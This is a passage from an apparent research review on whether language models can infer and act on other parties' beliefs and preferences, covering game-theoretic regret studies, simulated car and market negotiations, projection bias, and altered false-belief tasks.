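The word-choice test comes closest to isolating inference, as long as it scores whether a model changes its answer correctly when the other player's knowledge changes. The overall success rate is less informative because two copies of a model can agree just by tending to choose the same words. In Decrypto, the predictions about Eve would be similarly useful if models gave probabilities. A player's results are less useful because they also depend on vocabulary and on who wrote the hints.

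SOTOPIA-TOM's control experiment shows that thinking about others can improve how a model behaves in a group, but the overall score also depends on planning, obedience and formatting. The game ratings are the least specific measure of this ability. A strong Clocktower team probably understands its opponents, since it is hard to see how GPT-6 Astra's Demon could have won that game otherwise, but the rating doesn't measure how much of a team's success comes from that understanding. The Secret Mafia ratings from 2025 provide almost no evidence about it.

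## The gap between knowing a preference and using it

A model can work out what someone believes or wants and then act as though it hadn't. *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example, using stories like Sally's. In one, Owen thinks a suit is in the cupboard because he left before Nathan moved it to a basket, and both men plan to use it soon. GPT-4 answered 93 percent of questions about such beliefs correctly. But when it had to choose who to give helpful information to, it picked the person with the outdated belief only 50 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for random guessing. People found the choice easy, with at least 17 of 20 raters agreeing on each story they were shown.

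GPT-4 did much better when given a hint, either that Owen would look in the cupboard or just that the information concerned an item's location. It could act on the inference, but without a hint it failed to identify that one was needed.

### Predicting a move and answering it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, named the two abilities literal and functional theory of mind. The literal kind is "the ability to predict the behavior of others". The functional kind is the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to what they do, using only the record of the interaction and no further training.

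They measure the literal kind by how often a model's predictions are wrong. For the functional kind they use regret, which is the reward a player missed by not making the best replies:

regret = Σ (reward from the best reply − reward received)

They also calculate the regret a model would have if it always made the best reply to its own predictions. If this regret is low but the model's actual regret is high, the model predicted well but didn't use its predictions.

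The simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play averages 1 point per round less than always playing the winning move, a regret of 1 per round. The comparison program keeps a table of past results and doesn't model the partner.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly (%) | Regret if it had used its predictions | Actual regret |
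|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 32B | 64 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Table-based program | 97 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 70B correctly predicted that its partner would play rock again, yet it chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often. Riemer and colleagues argue that we would never expect this from a person. We assume that someone who can predict rock will play paper, so for people, testing the prediction is enough. They think this assumption fails for language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are therefore "broken" because they measure only prediction.

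Stronger models had the same problem in a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players prefer different concerts but would rather go together than alone. GPT-4 could state that taking turns was the sensible solution, but it didn't take turns. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, calls this the "knowing-doing gap". GPT-4 did take turns when the prompt told it to predict the other player's move first.

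### Is prediction the wrong thing to measure?

The best reply to Riemer and colleagues is that prediction is a separate ability worth measuring for its own sake. The employer in the job negotiation might only want a model to predict what the candidate cares about, so that she can do the bargaining herself. She would learn little from a test of functional theory of mind about how far to trust that prediction. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses like this, but add that people usually want a recommendation as well.

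Models can also play badly for reasons unrelated to other minds. In one version of the games, the prompt gave Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret at rock-paper-scissors was still 0.24, three times that of the table-based program. When the researchers stressed maximising reward but removed the record of past rounds, it did worse than random play. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did much better with either the payoffs or the history in the prompt than with both. These look like failures to read a payoff table in a long prompt.

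The prediction scores also depend heavily on the prompt format. Mixtral was right 97 percent of the time when it only had to continue the record of moves. That takes very little understanding of the partner, because after a long run of "rock" the most likely next word is "rock". Its accuracy fell to 60 percent when the prompt posed a question, and to 34 percent, which is chance level, when it reasoned step by step. In that last format, the gap was reversed, and Mixtral played better than it would have by acting on its predictions.

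Regret has the opposite weakness, because a player can have low regret without any beliefs about the partner. The table-based program just learns which moves score well. The distilled DeepSeek model may have done something similar, since it played almost perfectly while predicting only 64 percent of moves. Against a partner that responded to its moves, it was little better than random. Riemer and colleagues define the ability by what it achieves, so they accept a player that succeeds without representing anyone's mind. But to find out whether a model infers preferences, a researcher needs the prediction score as well as the regret. *DialToM* (2026), a test built on dialogues, has separate tasks for the two.

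Riemer and colleagues also propose checking the task itself by taking the best strategy against one partner, using it against another partner drawn at random, and measuring the regret. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, the regret is 1 per round, the same as for random play, so a player has to adapt to its partner. If the regret were close to zero, the same strategy would work against every partner, and a good result would not show that the player understood its partner.

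### Ten terms of a car purchase

In bargaining, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, a useful reply to someone's preferences may take several offers. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of a model negotiate the sale of a car. The deal has ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, type of car, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each side has its own randomly drawn weights for these terms. A deal is worth 0 to a party if it is the worst contract within that party's limits and 1 if it is ideal.

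Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions. The buyer, the seller, both or neither received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice, such as demanding something in return for conceding on the other side's critical terms. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, and the team repeated them with DeepSeek R1, both models from 2025.

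To check whether the negotiators had taken in this information, the researchers had a language model extract beliefs such as "the seller wants a higher price" from the reasoning text. A belief counted as correct if the term was among the other side's five most important and the direction was right. Informed buyers scored above 0.7 on this measure by the middle of the negotiation, and informed sellers took longer to reach that level. One buyer listed the seller's top three preferences before anyone had made an offer.

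The buyer had just read those preferences in its prompt, so this is evidence that it attended to them, not that it inferred them. That is fine for a study of how models use information. The extraction is a bigger worry because Cosentino and colleagues don't report whether human readers would find the same beliefs in the text. Uninformed negotiators also scored above chance, so they inferred something from the conversation.

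Here is what happened to the deals. The averages seem to cover only completed negotiations.

| Who had the list | Value to buyer | Value to seller | No deal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13 |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14 |

When only the seller knew the other side's preferences, the buyer did better and the seller slightly worse. The buyer's gain of 0.07 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss of 0.04 is less than two standard errors. With DeepSeek R1, the buyer again gained 0.07 and the seller lost 0.02. An informed buyer gained almost nothing with Qwen3 and lost a little with DeepSeek R1.

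However, if failed negotiations count as zero, the Qwen3 seller's average falls from 0.39 without the information to 0.31 with it, while the buyer's stays at about 0.56. By this measure, the information hurt the seller and did not help the buyer.

### Giving without getting

Cosentino and colleagues use two measures to find out what went wrong between the belief and the deal. The first is the concession, which adds up how far a new offer moves towards what the model thinks the other side wants:

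concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

Here d is 1 if the model infers that the other side wants more of something and −1 if it infers that they want less, and Δ is the change in the model's own offer. The second measure, own gain, is the average movement on the model's own top priorities, with movement that favors the model counted as positive.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts it from $40,000 to $37,000. Sellers can ask for between $25,000 and $55,000, so this is a change of −0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the concession is −1 × −0.1 = 0.1. The seller's top priorities are a high price, a low trade-in allowance and late delivery. If nothing else changes, the seller has simply given something away, and its own gain is (−0.1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = −0.03. If it also lowers the trade-in allowance from $6,000 to $4,000, a fifth of the range, it gets something in return for the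 price cut, and its gain is (−0.1 + 0.2 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.03.

In the experiments, own gain was usually near zero or negative on turns with a concession. It was lowest for whichever side had the list when the other side didn't. Sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, whether or not they had the list. Qwen3 buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted, but DeepSeek R1 buyers, like the sellers, tended to offer it.

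A low own gain doesn't necessarily mean bad bargaining. Negotiators who open by asking for everything they want can only move away from it, so all their later offers will have negative own gain. The measure is also calculated from one side's offers at a time. If the seller cuts the price and the buyer responds by accepting later delivery, that compensation is in the buyer's offer, so it isn't counted in the score for the seller's offer. The measure also leaves out the size of the weights. If the seller in the example has a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.2 on the trade-in, the seller's second offer loses 0.06 on price and gains 0.04 on the trade-in, leaving the seller worse off despite the positive score.

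The final contracts are better evidence. When the two sides wanted different car types, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer's choice prevailed 63 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the term. A seller who gave way on the car type or interior could reasonably have asked for more money, but the average price differed by less than $1,000 between deals where the seller gave way and deals where the buyer did. Car type and interior together made up more than half of what buyers cared about, and price only 17 percent, so sellers were giving up terms that buyers valued highly for little or no extra money.

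In 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price either side mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about money. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which a negotiator stays close to the first number mentioned. They didn't assign opening prices at random, so something else might have affected both prices, though apparently not the preference weights that were supposed to guide the bargaining.

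They also tried to fix the problem with a template. Before every offer, each negotiator had to name a term to concede and a term to demand, then write a package in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". The packages made sense individually but often clashed. One buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

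The template didn't bring deals closer to the Pareto frontier. Informed pairs ended up 0.053 away from it without the template and 0.058 away with it. They failed to reach a deal in 13 percent of negotiations without the template and 20 percent with it, but this difference could be chance. Two sets of negotiations with neither lists nor templates had failure rates of 5 and 13 percent.

Giving the template to only one side would have been a useful test, because if it makes a negotiator better at claiming value, its effect may cancel out when both sides have it. The lists did help the pair, cutting the average distance from the frontier from 0.084 to 0.053 when neither side had the template. So the models used the information to find better deals but not to get a bigger share of them.

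### When everyone knows everyone's limits

In November 2026, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues reported in *Who Should Know What?* that newer models can have nearly the opposite problem. They tested ten models in markets where they could vary what each participant knew about the others without changing anything else.

One market is a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, all played by copies of the same model. Each buyer has a private value for one item and each seller has a private cost. They submit prices once, without talking. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is below the asking price.

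In one condition, participants know who values the item most and whose costs are lowest, but not the numbers. In the full-disclosure condition, they know every value and cost. The table shows the share of the maximum possible gain that five of the models achieved.

| | Rankings only (%) | Full disclosure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 64 |
| Grok 4.7 | 97 | 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 |
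| GPT-5.1 | 99 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 92 |

Nine of the ten models, all but Gemini 3.7 Flash, did worse with full disclosure. The auction still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have produced over 99 percent of the available gains. The losses came from the prices they named. Suppose a buyer values the item at 90 and the seller's cost is 30. If neither knows the other's number, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask for 50, and they trade at 60. If both know both numbers, the buyer might bid 45 because the seller could accept it, while the seller asks for 75 because the buyer could pay it. They don't trade, and they lose the 60-point gain they could have shared.

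These models clearly used their information about the other side, but they didn't account for the fact that the other side had just as much information about them and the same incentive to use it. Doing so takes second-order reasoning, which de Weerd and colleagues built into their agents for Colored Trails. Some failures are understandable, because many prices would suit both sides and the participants couldn't discuss which to choose. But the midpoint between value and cost is an obvious Schelling point, and one might have expected copies of the same model to settle on it.

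Information did help the side that had it. In a smaller test with four models, giving exact numbers only to sellers raised the sellers' share of the gains, and giving them only to buyers lowered it. Erdogan and colleagues also had pairs of models bargain over a single item. When a GPT-5.1 seller could make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, its average share in completed deals was 69 percent if it knew only that a profitable price existed and 97 percent if it knew the buyer's exact value.

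Full disclosure sometimes helped. When two agents swapped two kinds of goods, disclosing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 percent. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, exact values helped nine of the ten models. All the models ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better with more reasoning.

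### Do better scores help people?

If models often fail to use what they know about others, improving their theory-of-mind scores may not make them more useful. Gong and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with four methods that other researchers had developed to raise such scores. Two are prompts. One prompt has the model anticipate what the user will need next, and the other has it consider the user's perspective before answering. The first is adapted from a method that Zhou and colleagues used on a task of choosing whom to help, where it raised GPT-4's score from 50 to 71 percent. The other two methods train the model on stories about beliefs, one with example answers and one with reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues applied all four methods to Llama 3.1 8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o, where they couldn't use it. Both models date from 2024.

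None of the methods reliably improved performance in simulated conversations about maths, physics, moral questions, document editing or code. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the questions rose from 83.2 to at most 83.4 percent. In simulated emotional-support conversations, the prompts raised GPT-4o's ratings, for example from 7.37 to 7.58 in a counselling test. Training Llama with reinforcement learning lowered its ratings for ethics and overall quality of support.

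Then 100 people each discussed a problem such as a job crisis with several anonymous versions of one of the models. They ranked the replies in each of three rounds, and the conversation continued from the reply they liked best. If people had no preference among the four versions of GPT-4o, each version's average rank would be 2.5. The averages were between 2.43 and 2.56, with the ordinary version in the middle. The differences for Llama were just as small.

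This doesn't quite show that better theory of mind is useless to users, because most of the methods hardly improved it. On one set of stories, GPT-4o's score rose from 49 percent to at most 52. On another set, the perspective-taking prompt slightly lowered both models' scores. Users might not notice such small improvements in any ability.

The exception is Llama after reinforcement learning, whose score on that second set rose from 61 to 81 percent. But people ranked its replies first only 11 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for ordinary Llama, so its large gain on questions about stories brought no visible benefit in conversation. The training may have taught the model how such stories work but little about people, or it may have made its replies worse in other ways. The human study covered only emotional conversations, so we don't know whether people working on code or documents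 would have noticed a difference.

### Unable or too agreeable?

A model that gives things away as a seller may be unable to plan a trade, or it may be able to plan one but have learned in training to be agreeable. These two problems would need different remedies, and the bargaining studies can't be used to distinguish them.

Cosentino and colleagues' instructions could explain some of the generosity. They told informed negotiators never to concede for free, but they also told everyone that "making a deal is important" and that any deal above the reservation value is better than none. Since the reservation value was the worst contract within a party's limits, almost any offer met this standard. But Qwen3 buyers had the same instructions and were less generous, so perhaps the model has learned that sellers should please their customers. Agreeableness alone doesn't explain everything either,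 because it should have led the informed Qwen3 sellers to close more deals, and they closed fewer.

Erdogan and colleagues told models to maximise their own payoff and, in the bargaining game, that there was no reward for agreement or fairness. The models demanded a lot, which suggests that agreeableness, where it exists, depends on the situation and the wording. But the models were also newer and the games simpler than a ten-term contract, so the prompt may not have caused the difference.

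Riemer and colleagues tested a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which the partner always chooses the same concert, so the best reply is to go along. An agreeable model should do this very well. Yet Llama 3 70B had a regret of at least 0.79 per round, even when the prompt stated the partner's choice and told the model to maximise its reward, while the table-based program had 0.21. Agreeableness therefore cannot explain the model's poor result in this game.

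The models' internal states provide similar evidence. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that open-weight models would have earned more in about 95 percent of games if they had acted optimally on the beliefs that probes found in them. The models favoured actions labelled with particular letters, although the labels had nothing to do with the other player. Versions that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions had similar gaps, so instruction training can't be the whole cause.

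Some failures may simply result from the order in which a model writes its answer. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations. In 11 of them, it wrote in its explanation that it should refuse. As a buyer who valued an item at 41.4, it chose to accept a price of 55, then calculated that this would lose 13.6 and wrote "reject instead". The response format put the decision first and the explanation last, so the model may have calculated the loss only after choosing to accept.

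Other models do use accurate beliefs. GPT-5.4 chose better moves in hide-and-seek when it was given its opponent's true expectations, although correct probabilities about the seller barely helped Claude Opus 4.7 in TERMS-Bench. In the prisoner's dilemma games that Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied, the model usually cooperated with an opponent that copied its moves if it had correctly identified that opponent, and tended to defect if it hadn't.

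To separate inability from agreeableness, researchers could give a model both sides' preferences in the car negotiation, then have it advise a human seller in some runs and play the seller in others. The best offer is the same in both roles. If the model recommends a good trade as an adviser but doesn't propose it as the seller, it can plan one, and something else is stopping it from making the offer. If its advice is as poor as its bargaining, it probably can't plan one.

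## Models that read their own preferences into others

If the employer and the candidate meet halfway on the start date, they lose 17.5 points, because both of them want him to start early. People often make this kind of mistake. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes a simulated negotiation over eight issues in which the psychologist Leigh Thompson gave both sides the same preference on two. Even so, 39 percent of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of those two issues. Negotiators who did get that outcome often thought they had beaten the other side. Researchers call this incompatibility bias, the assumption that the other side must want the opposite of what you want.

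Thompson and Hastie measured how such assumptions change during a negotiation. According to Drake's *To Err is Human* (1995), 180 people negotiated the sale of a car, with five options for each of four issues: financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate. Each side valued two of the issues more than the other side did, so they could trade concessions. Participants guessed the other side's payoffs at the start, after five minutes and at the end. Nearly all assumed that each issue mattered as much to the other side as it did to them. Most of those who learned otherwise did so in the first few minutes.

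Projecting one's own priorities onto the other party is a different mistake from failing to see that both want the same thing on an issue. Suppose the employer puts 60 points on salary, 25 on remote days and 15 on the start date. She assumes that the candidate has the same weights but wants the opposite outcome on all three issues. She is projecting her weights onto him, but not her wish for an early start, which he in fact shares. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors were unrelated, so a model may make either one without the other.

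*Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* focuses on the first mistake. In its three experiments, people thought the issues they cared about were also more important to their opponent, whatever the opponent really wanted. In De Dreu's (2014) account, negotiators who know nothing about the other side's priorities fill the gap by assuming that those priorities are the same as their own.

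### Freezing the conversation

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested language models for both mistakes. Their program generated 40 scenarios about job offers and supplier contracts. Each scenario has five issues: two that the sides can trade, one distributive, one compatible and one that matters little to either side. Two models negotiated each scenario four times, playing both roles under two sets of instructions, for a total of 160 negotiations. One set told the models to describe their priorities truthfully, and the other allowed them to misrepresent them. The paper doesn't name the models, so we can't tie the results to particular ones.

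The researchers then froze the transcripts and had a single model, the reader, answer questions about them. The questions covered what one negotiator's partner cared about most, the partner's full ranking and weights, any compatible issues, the partner's reservation value, and how confident the reader was. The questions came in nine versions for each of the two sides in each of the 160 negotiations, which makes 2,880 probes.

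One version addresses the reader as the negotiator, and another as an uninvolved analyst. Two more change the analyst's own points, two change the tone of the partner's messages, and two describe the partner as senior and junior respectively. The last version asks what the partner believes about the negotiator. The partner's offers are identical in every version, so a systematic difference in the reader's answers between two versions can't come from the evidence about the partner. The tone versions are an exception because they also change the partner's wording.

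### No better than a random acceptable deal

The models reached a deal in 96.2 percent of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Here is how their deals compare with a random deal that both sides would accept.

| | Models' deals (%) | Random acceptable deal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Joint value lost | 20.5 | 24.1 |
| Shared favourite on the compatible issue | 23.4 | 24.8 |

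The models clearly lost less value than the random deal. But on the compatible issue, they missed the option they both preferred in 76.6 percent of deals, which is indistinguishable from the random result. The models lost 19.5 percent of the value when told to be truthful and 21.6 percent when they could mislead each other, so deception explains little of the loss.

Li and colleagues see the missed issue as a sign of incompatibility bias. That is plausible, because whoever proposed the final deal must have suggested a setting worse for both sides than the best one. However, the models could roughly match the random average without behaving randomly, for example if a quarter of the pairs noticed that they agreed and the others always met halfway. A breakdown of the settings they chose would help, since many halfway compromises would suggest that they assumed a conflict, while an even spread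 would suggest that they paid the issue little attention. The measure also counts a deal one step from the shared favourite and a deal at the opposite end as equal misses.

A negotiator can also reach a bad deal after correctly inferring what the other side wants. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people sometimes accept a worse deal even when they know that their interests match.

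The probes therefore included direct questions about compatible issues. When addressed as the negotiator, the reader identified the right one 36.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues say that the models were above chance on every measure of this kind, but the chance level is unclear because the reader could list any number of issues. Naming two of the five at random would include the right one 40 percent of the time.

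### Changing only the reader's points

The projection test gives the analyst its own stake in deals of this kind, with points that match the partner's in one version and reverse them in the other. The candidate in the job negotiation, for example, puts 55 points on remote days, 25 on salary and 20 on an early start, so an analyst with reversed points would have the most on the early start and the fewest on remote days. A perfect analyst would give the same answer in both versions.

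| What changed | Top priority correct (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's points match the partner's, or are reversed | 66.6 and 51.6 | 15.0 |
| Partner sounds assertive, or accommodating | 52.5 and 47.2 | 5.3 |
| Partner is senior, or junior | 52.8 and 52.8 | 0.0 |

The 15-point difference is too large to be chance (the 95 percent interval is 10.9 to 19.1), and it was similar whichever model had played which role. But projection accounts for only a minority of the reader's answers. The scores are exactly what the reader would get if it copied its own top priority 15 percent of the time and otherwise inferred the partner's with 61 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

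The reader also recognised the compatible issue about equally often whether its points matched the partner's (34.1 percent of the time) or were reversed (35.3 percent). This fits Thompson and Hastie's finding that the two errors are separate, so the projection test doesn't explain why the negotiators missed the issue they agreed on.

When the analyst had the negotiator's original points, it was right 53.8 percent of the time, close to its score with reversed points. The two negotiators never share a top priority, so an analyst that copied the negotiator's would be wrong even with the original points. The close scores therefore don't show that similar preferences help more than opposed ones hurt. An analyst with no points at all would be a better baseline. Among people, Thompson (1995) found in *They saw a negotiation* that neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators themselves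 to notice compatible interests.

Li and colleagues also conclude that negotiating a deal gives no advantage over reading someone else's transcript, since the analyst's score was about the same as the 51.2 percent the reader scored when addressed as the negotiator. Their design can't test this claim, because both scores come from questions about a finished transcript.

The small effects of tone and status make it less likely that the reader follows any cue in the prompt. It's harder to conclude that tone matters a third as much as self-interest, because the size of each effect depends on how large a change was made. Reversing someone's preferences is about the largest change that can be made to them, while the rewritten messages only had to sound a little firmer or softer.

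Describing the partner as senior did change one answer, raising the reader's estimate of the partner's reservation value by 1.1 points even though the transcript was the same. The reader would have been exactly right if it had assumed that the partner's reservation value matched its own, because the scenarios set every reservation value at 30 points out of 100. Its estimates were off by 23 points on average. Nearly all of them must have been too high, because the error grew by almost as much as the estimate when the partner was senior. But the probes apparently gave the reader only its own points and not its own reservation value, so it had no value to project onto the partner.

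The reader's confidence was little help in spotting its mistakes, averaging 0.54 when it identified the top priority correctly and 0.52 when it did not.

### How shared preferences inflate a score

A model that attributes its own top priority to the other person is right whenever they share that priority, even though it has inferred nothing about them. Suppose model A never does this and infers the right priority 60 percent of the time. Model B copies its own priority in 40 percent of cases and is right half the time in the rest. The table uses the estimates above to show scores for both models and the reader.

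| Pairs with the same top priority | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | Li and colleagues' reader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 52 |
| Half | 60 | 50 | 59 |
| All | 60 | 70 | 67 |

Model B is worse at inference than model A but scores higher if enough of the characters want the same things. A test designer might create such characters by accident, for example by writing a story about two friends with similar tastes. This is why Li and colleagues want separate scores for similar and opposed pairs. The gap between the two scores also roughly measures projection, and it's zero for model A.

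Li and colleagues' result comes from a single reader, but Rocca and colleagues' word-choice game provides some support for it. In that game, models that picked the word for their own profession often also ignored or made up information about what the other player knew. Projection may therefore partly substitute for information that a model has failed to track.

### When your own preferences are evidence

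Relying on yourself isn't always a mistake. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain an argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that your own opinion is a sample of one from the population. They give the example of two urns, one with 60 percent blue chips and the other with 40 percent. If you pick an urn at random and draw a blue chip, the probability that you have the mostly blue urn rises from 50 percent to

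0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6

A single chip is weak evidence, but it's better than none. In the same way, if you like a film and know nothing else about it, you should raise your estimate of how many other people like it.

How much you should rely on your own attitudes to predict someone else's depends on whom you are judging. In Hoch (1987), *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, people predicted the attitudes of American consumers, fellow graduate students or their spouses. Of those predicting consumers' attitudes, 63 percent relied too much on their own, compared with 16 percent for fellow students and 24 percent for spouses. Across all three groups, 65 percent of people would have been more accurate if they had relied on their own attitudes more, partly because they made poor use of other information.

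Even a weak resemblance can decide a close case. Suppose a transcript leaves the reader torn between salary and remote days as the candidate's top priority, and the reader cares most about remote days itself. With five issues, two people would share a top priority 20 percent of the time by chance. If the reader thinks that people with a stake in such deals share one 30 percent of the time, and that every other combination is equally likely, the probability that the candidate cares most about remote days is

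0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 4) = 0.63

The reader should then answer "remote days". Its own preferences could strongly affect its accuracy even though it gives them little weight. Li and colleagues' figures are compatible with this, since reversing the reader's own weights moved the weights it attributed to the partner by only 6.5 points.

The researchers chose the reader's points, so those points were no guide to what the partner wanted, but the reader may not have had that information. If it was using its points as weak evidence of the partner's preferences, they should affect its inferences less when the partner states a priority clearly, and not at all when the prompt explains that the points have nothing to do with the partner. If the effect is just as large in those cases, it can't be defended as a reasonable use of weak evidence.

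Krueger and Clement's second experiment suggests another check, which is to compare how much someone's own answer and another person's answer each affect their estimates. They asked 97 students whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and what share of people would agree. The students also learned how another randomly chosen person had answered. Statistically, the two answers should count equally, but the students' own answers shifted their final estimates by 21 points, while the other person's shifted them by less than 10. People therefore project more than Dawes's argument can justify. In the first experiment, neither a warning about the bias nor feedback on the right answers got rid of the bias.

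A tester could show the model an unrelated negotiator's points instead of giving it points of its own. If those points shifted its answers as much as its own points did, egocentrism would not be the cause. The model might be treating any negotiator as evidence about others, or repeating numbers from its prompt.

A stereotype of what people in the other role want may also be a better guide than one's own preferences. Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, found that people who had such a stereotype reached highly efficient deals very quickly. Even when the stereotype didn't fit, their deals were no less efficient than those of people without one.

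### Predicting what the partner believes

In the last kind of probe, the model takes one negotiator's perspective and predicts what the partner thinks that negotiator cares about most. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 percent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models follow the conversation far better than they infer what the speakers are thinking.

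The reader can't have got this score just by naming the negotiator's true priority, because that would have matched the partner's belief only when the belief was correct, which was 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also say that the reader remains accurate precisely when the partner is wrong, but their own figures suggest that this is too strong.

The reader gave 320 answers, one for each side of the 160 negotiations. Of these, 232 (72.5 percent) matched the partner's belief and 220 matched the true priority. The partner's belief was correct in 164 cases, so each of those answers matched both or neither. In the other 156, the belief was false and no answer could match both. The totals therefore imply that between 68 and 84 of those 156 answers (44 to 54 percent) matched the partner's false belief, which is better than chance but well below the 72.5 percent for all answers.

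Even this success may partly reflect the reader agreeing with itself. The partner's "reported belief" came from the same reader, answering questions about the same transcript from the partner's side. If the reader misunderstood a bluff about the start date, it could make the same mistake when predicting the partner's belief, and the two answers would match. As with the identical players in Decrypto, a match doesn't show whether the reader would understand someone who thinks differently.

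Having a second model from another company read the same negotiation would help, though perhaps less than expected. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how they would behave in various situations. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. If models also read negotiations in similar ways, two of them may agree without either having worked out what a particular partner thinks. A more convincing test would be to have a model negotiate with people, ask those people what they believe about it, and see whether it can predict their answers.

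### Better readings and better deals

Li and colleagues split the deals into two halves according to how accurately the reader had described the partners. In the more accurate half, 26.7 percent of deals included the shared favourite on the compatible issue, compared with 18.8 percent in the less accurate half. The gap is little more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Lost value differed even less, at 20.0 percent in the more accurate half and 21.3 percent in the less accurate half.

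A real correlation could also arise because some negotiators state their preferences more clearly. A candidate who says plainly that he wants to start early makes a good deal easier to reach, and also makes it easier for someone reading the transcript later to work out what he wants. The model that read the transcript was at most one of the two that negotiated, so its accuracy may reflect how clear the conversation was more than how well the negotiators understood each other. Li and colleagues call the link descriptive and suggest varying what negotiators know before they start. Cosentino and colleagues varied this with other models in their car negotiations, and the side that knew more didn't reliably get a better deal.

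Li and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce projection, such as having a model write down what it thinks its partner wants before it sees its own points. Some human evidence supports this kind of remedy. In the 2014 egocentrism experiments, people judged their opponent's interests more accurately when they focused on those interests instead of their own.

Another option is to use a model with no stake in the deal. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) puts a model between two real parties, and the model must infer each side's interests from a short, confidential conversation. It then proposes a replacement for their agreement, which takes effect only if both accept. Bazerman recommends a similar procedure with a human third party. A model in this role has no points of its own to project onto the parties, but it also hears from both sides in confidence, so we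 couldn't tell from a better deal which advantage had helped.

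## Whether correct answers survive changes to the test

Li and colleagues changed the reader's own points but not the negotiation, so the reader's answers should have stayed the same. With stories like Sally's, researchers also change a detail that should change the answer, then check whether the model's answer changes.

### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

In early 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that a GPT-3 model from January 2022 solved 70 percent of 40 false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. In one task, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so she reads the label. The newer GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate.

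*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of the story and recorded how likely the model was to complete "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate".

| Version | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | chocolate | 99 |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95 |
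| Sam can't read | nothing in particular | 98 |
| A friend she believes told her it holds popcorn | popcorn | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87 |

If a model has learned from many stories like the original that people believe labels, it will answer "chocolate" all five times and be right once. Someone who considers what Sam can see, read and remember will be right every time. Testing both on a hundred more stories like the original wouldn't reveal the difference. Ullman compares this to a machine that hasn't learned to multiply but averages over 99 percent, because it gets 100 easy multiplications right and fails only at 213 × 261.

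GPT-3.5's answers also depended on the exact text of the prompt. For the transparent bag, it completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" more often than "chocolate". An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the reverse, apparently because its prompt contained an extra space.

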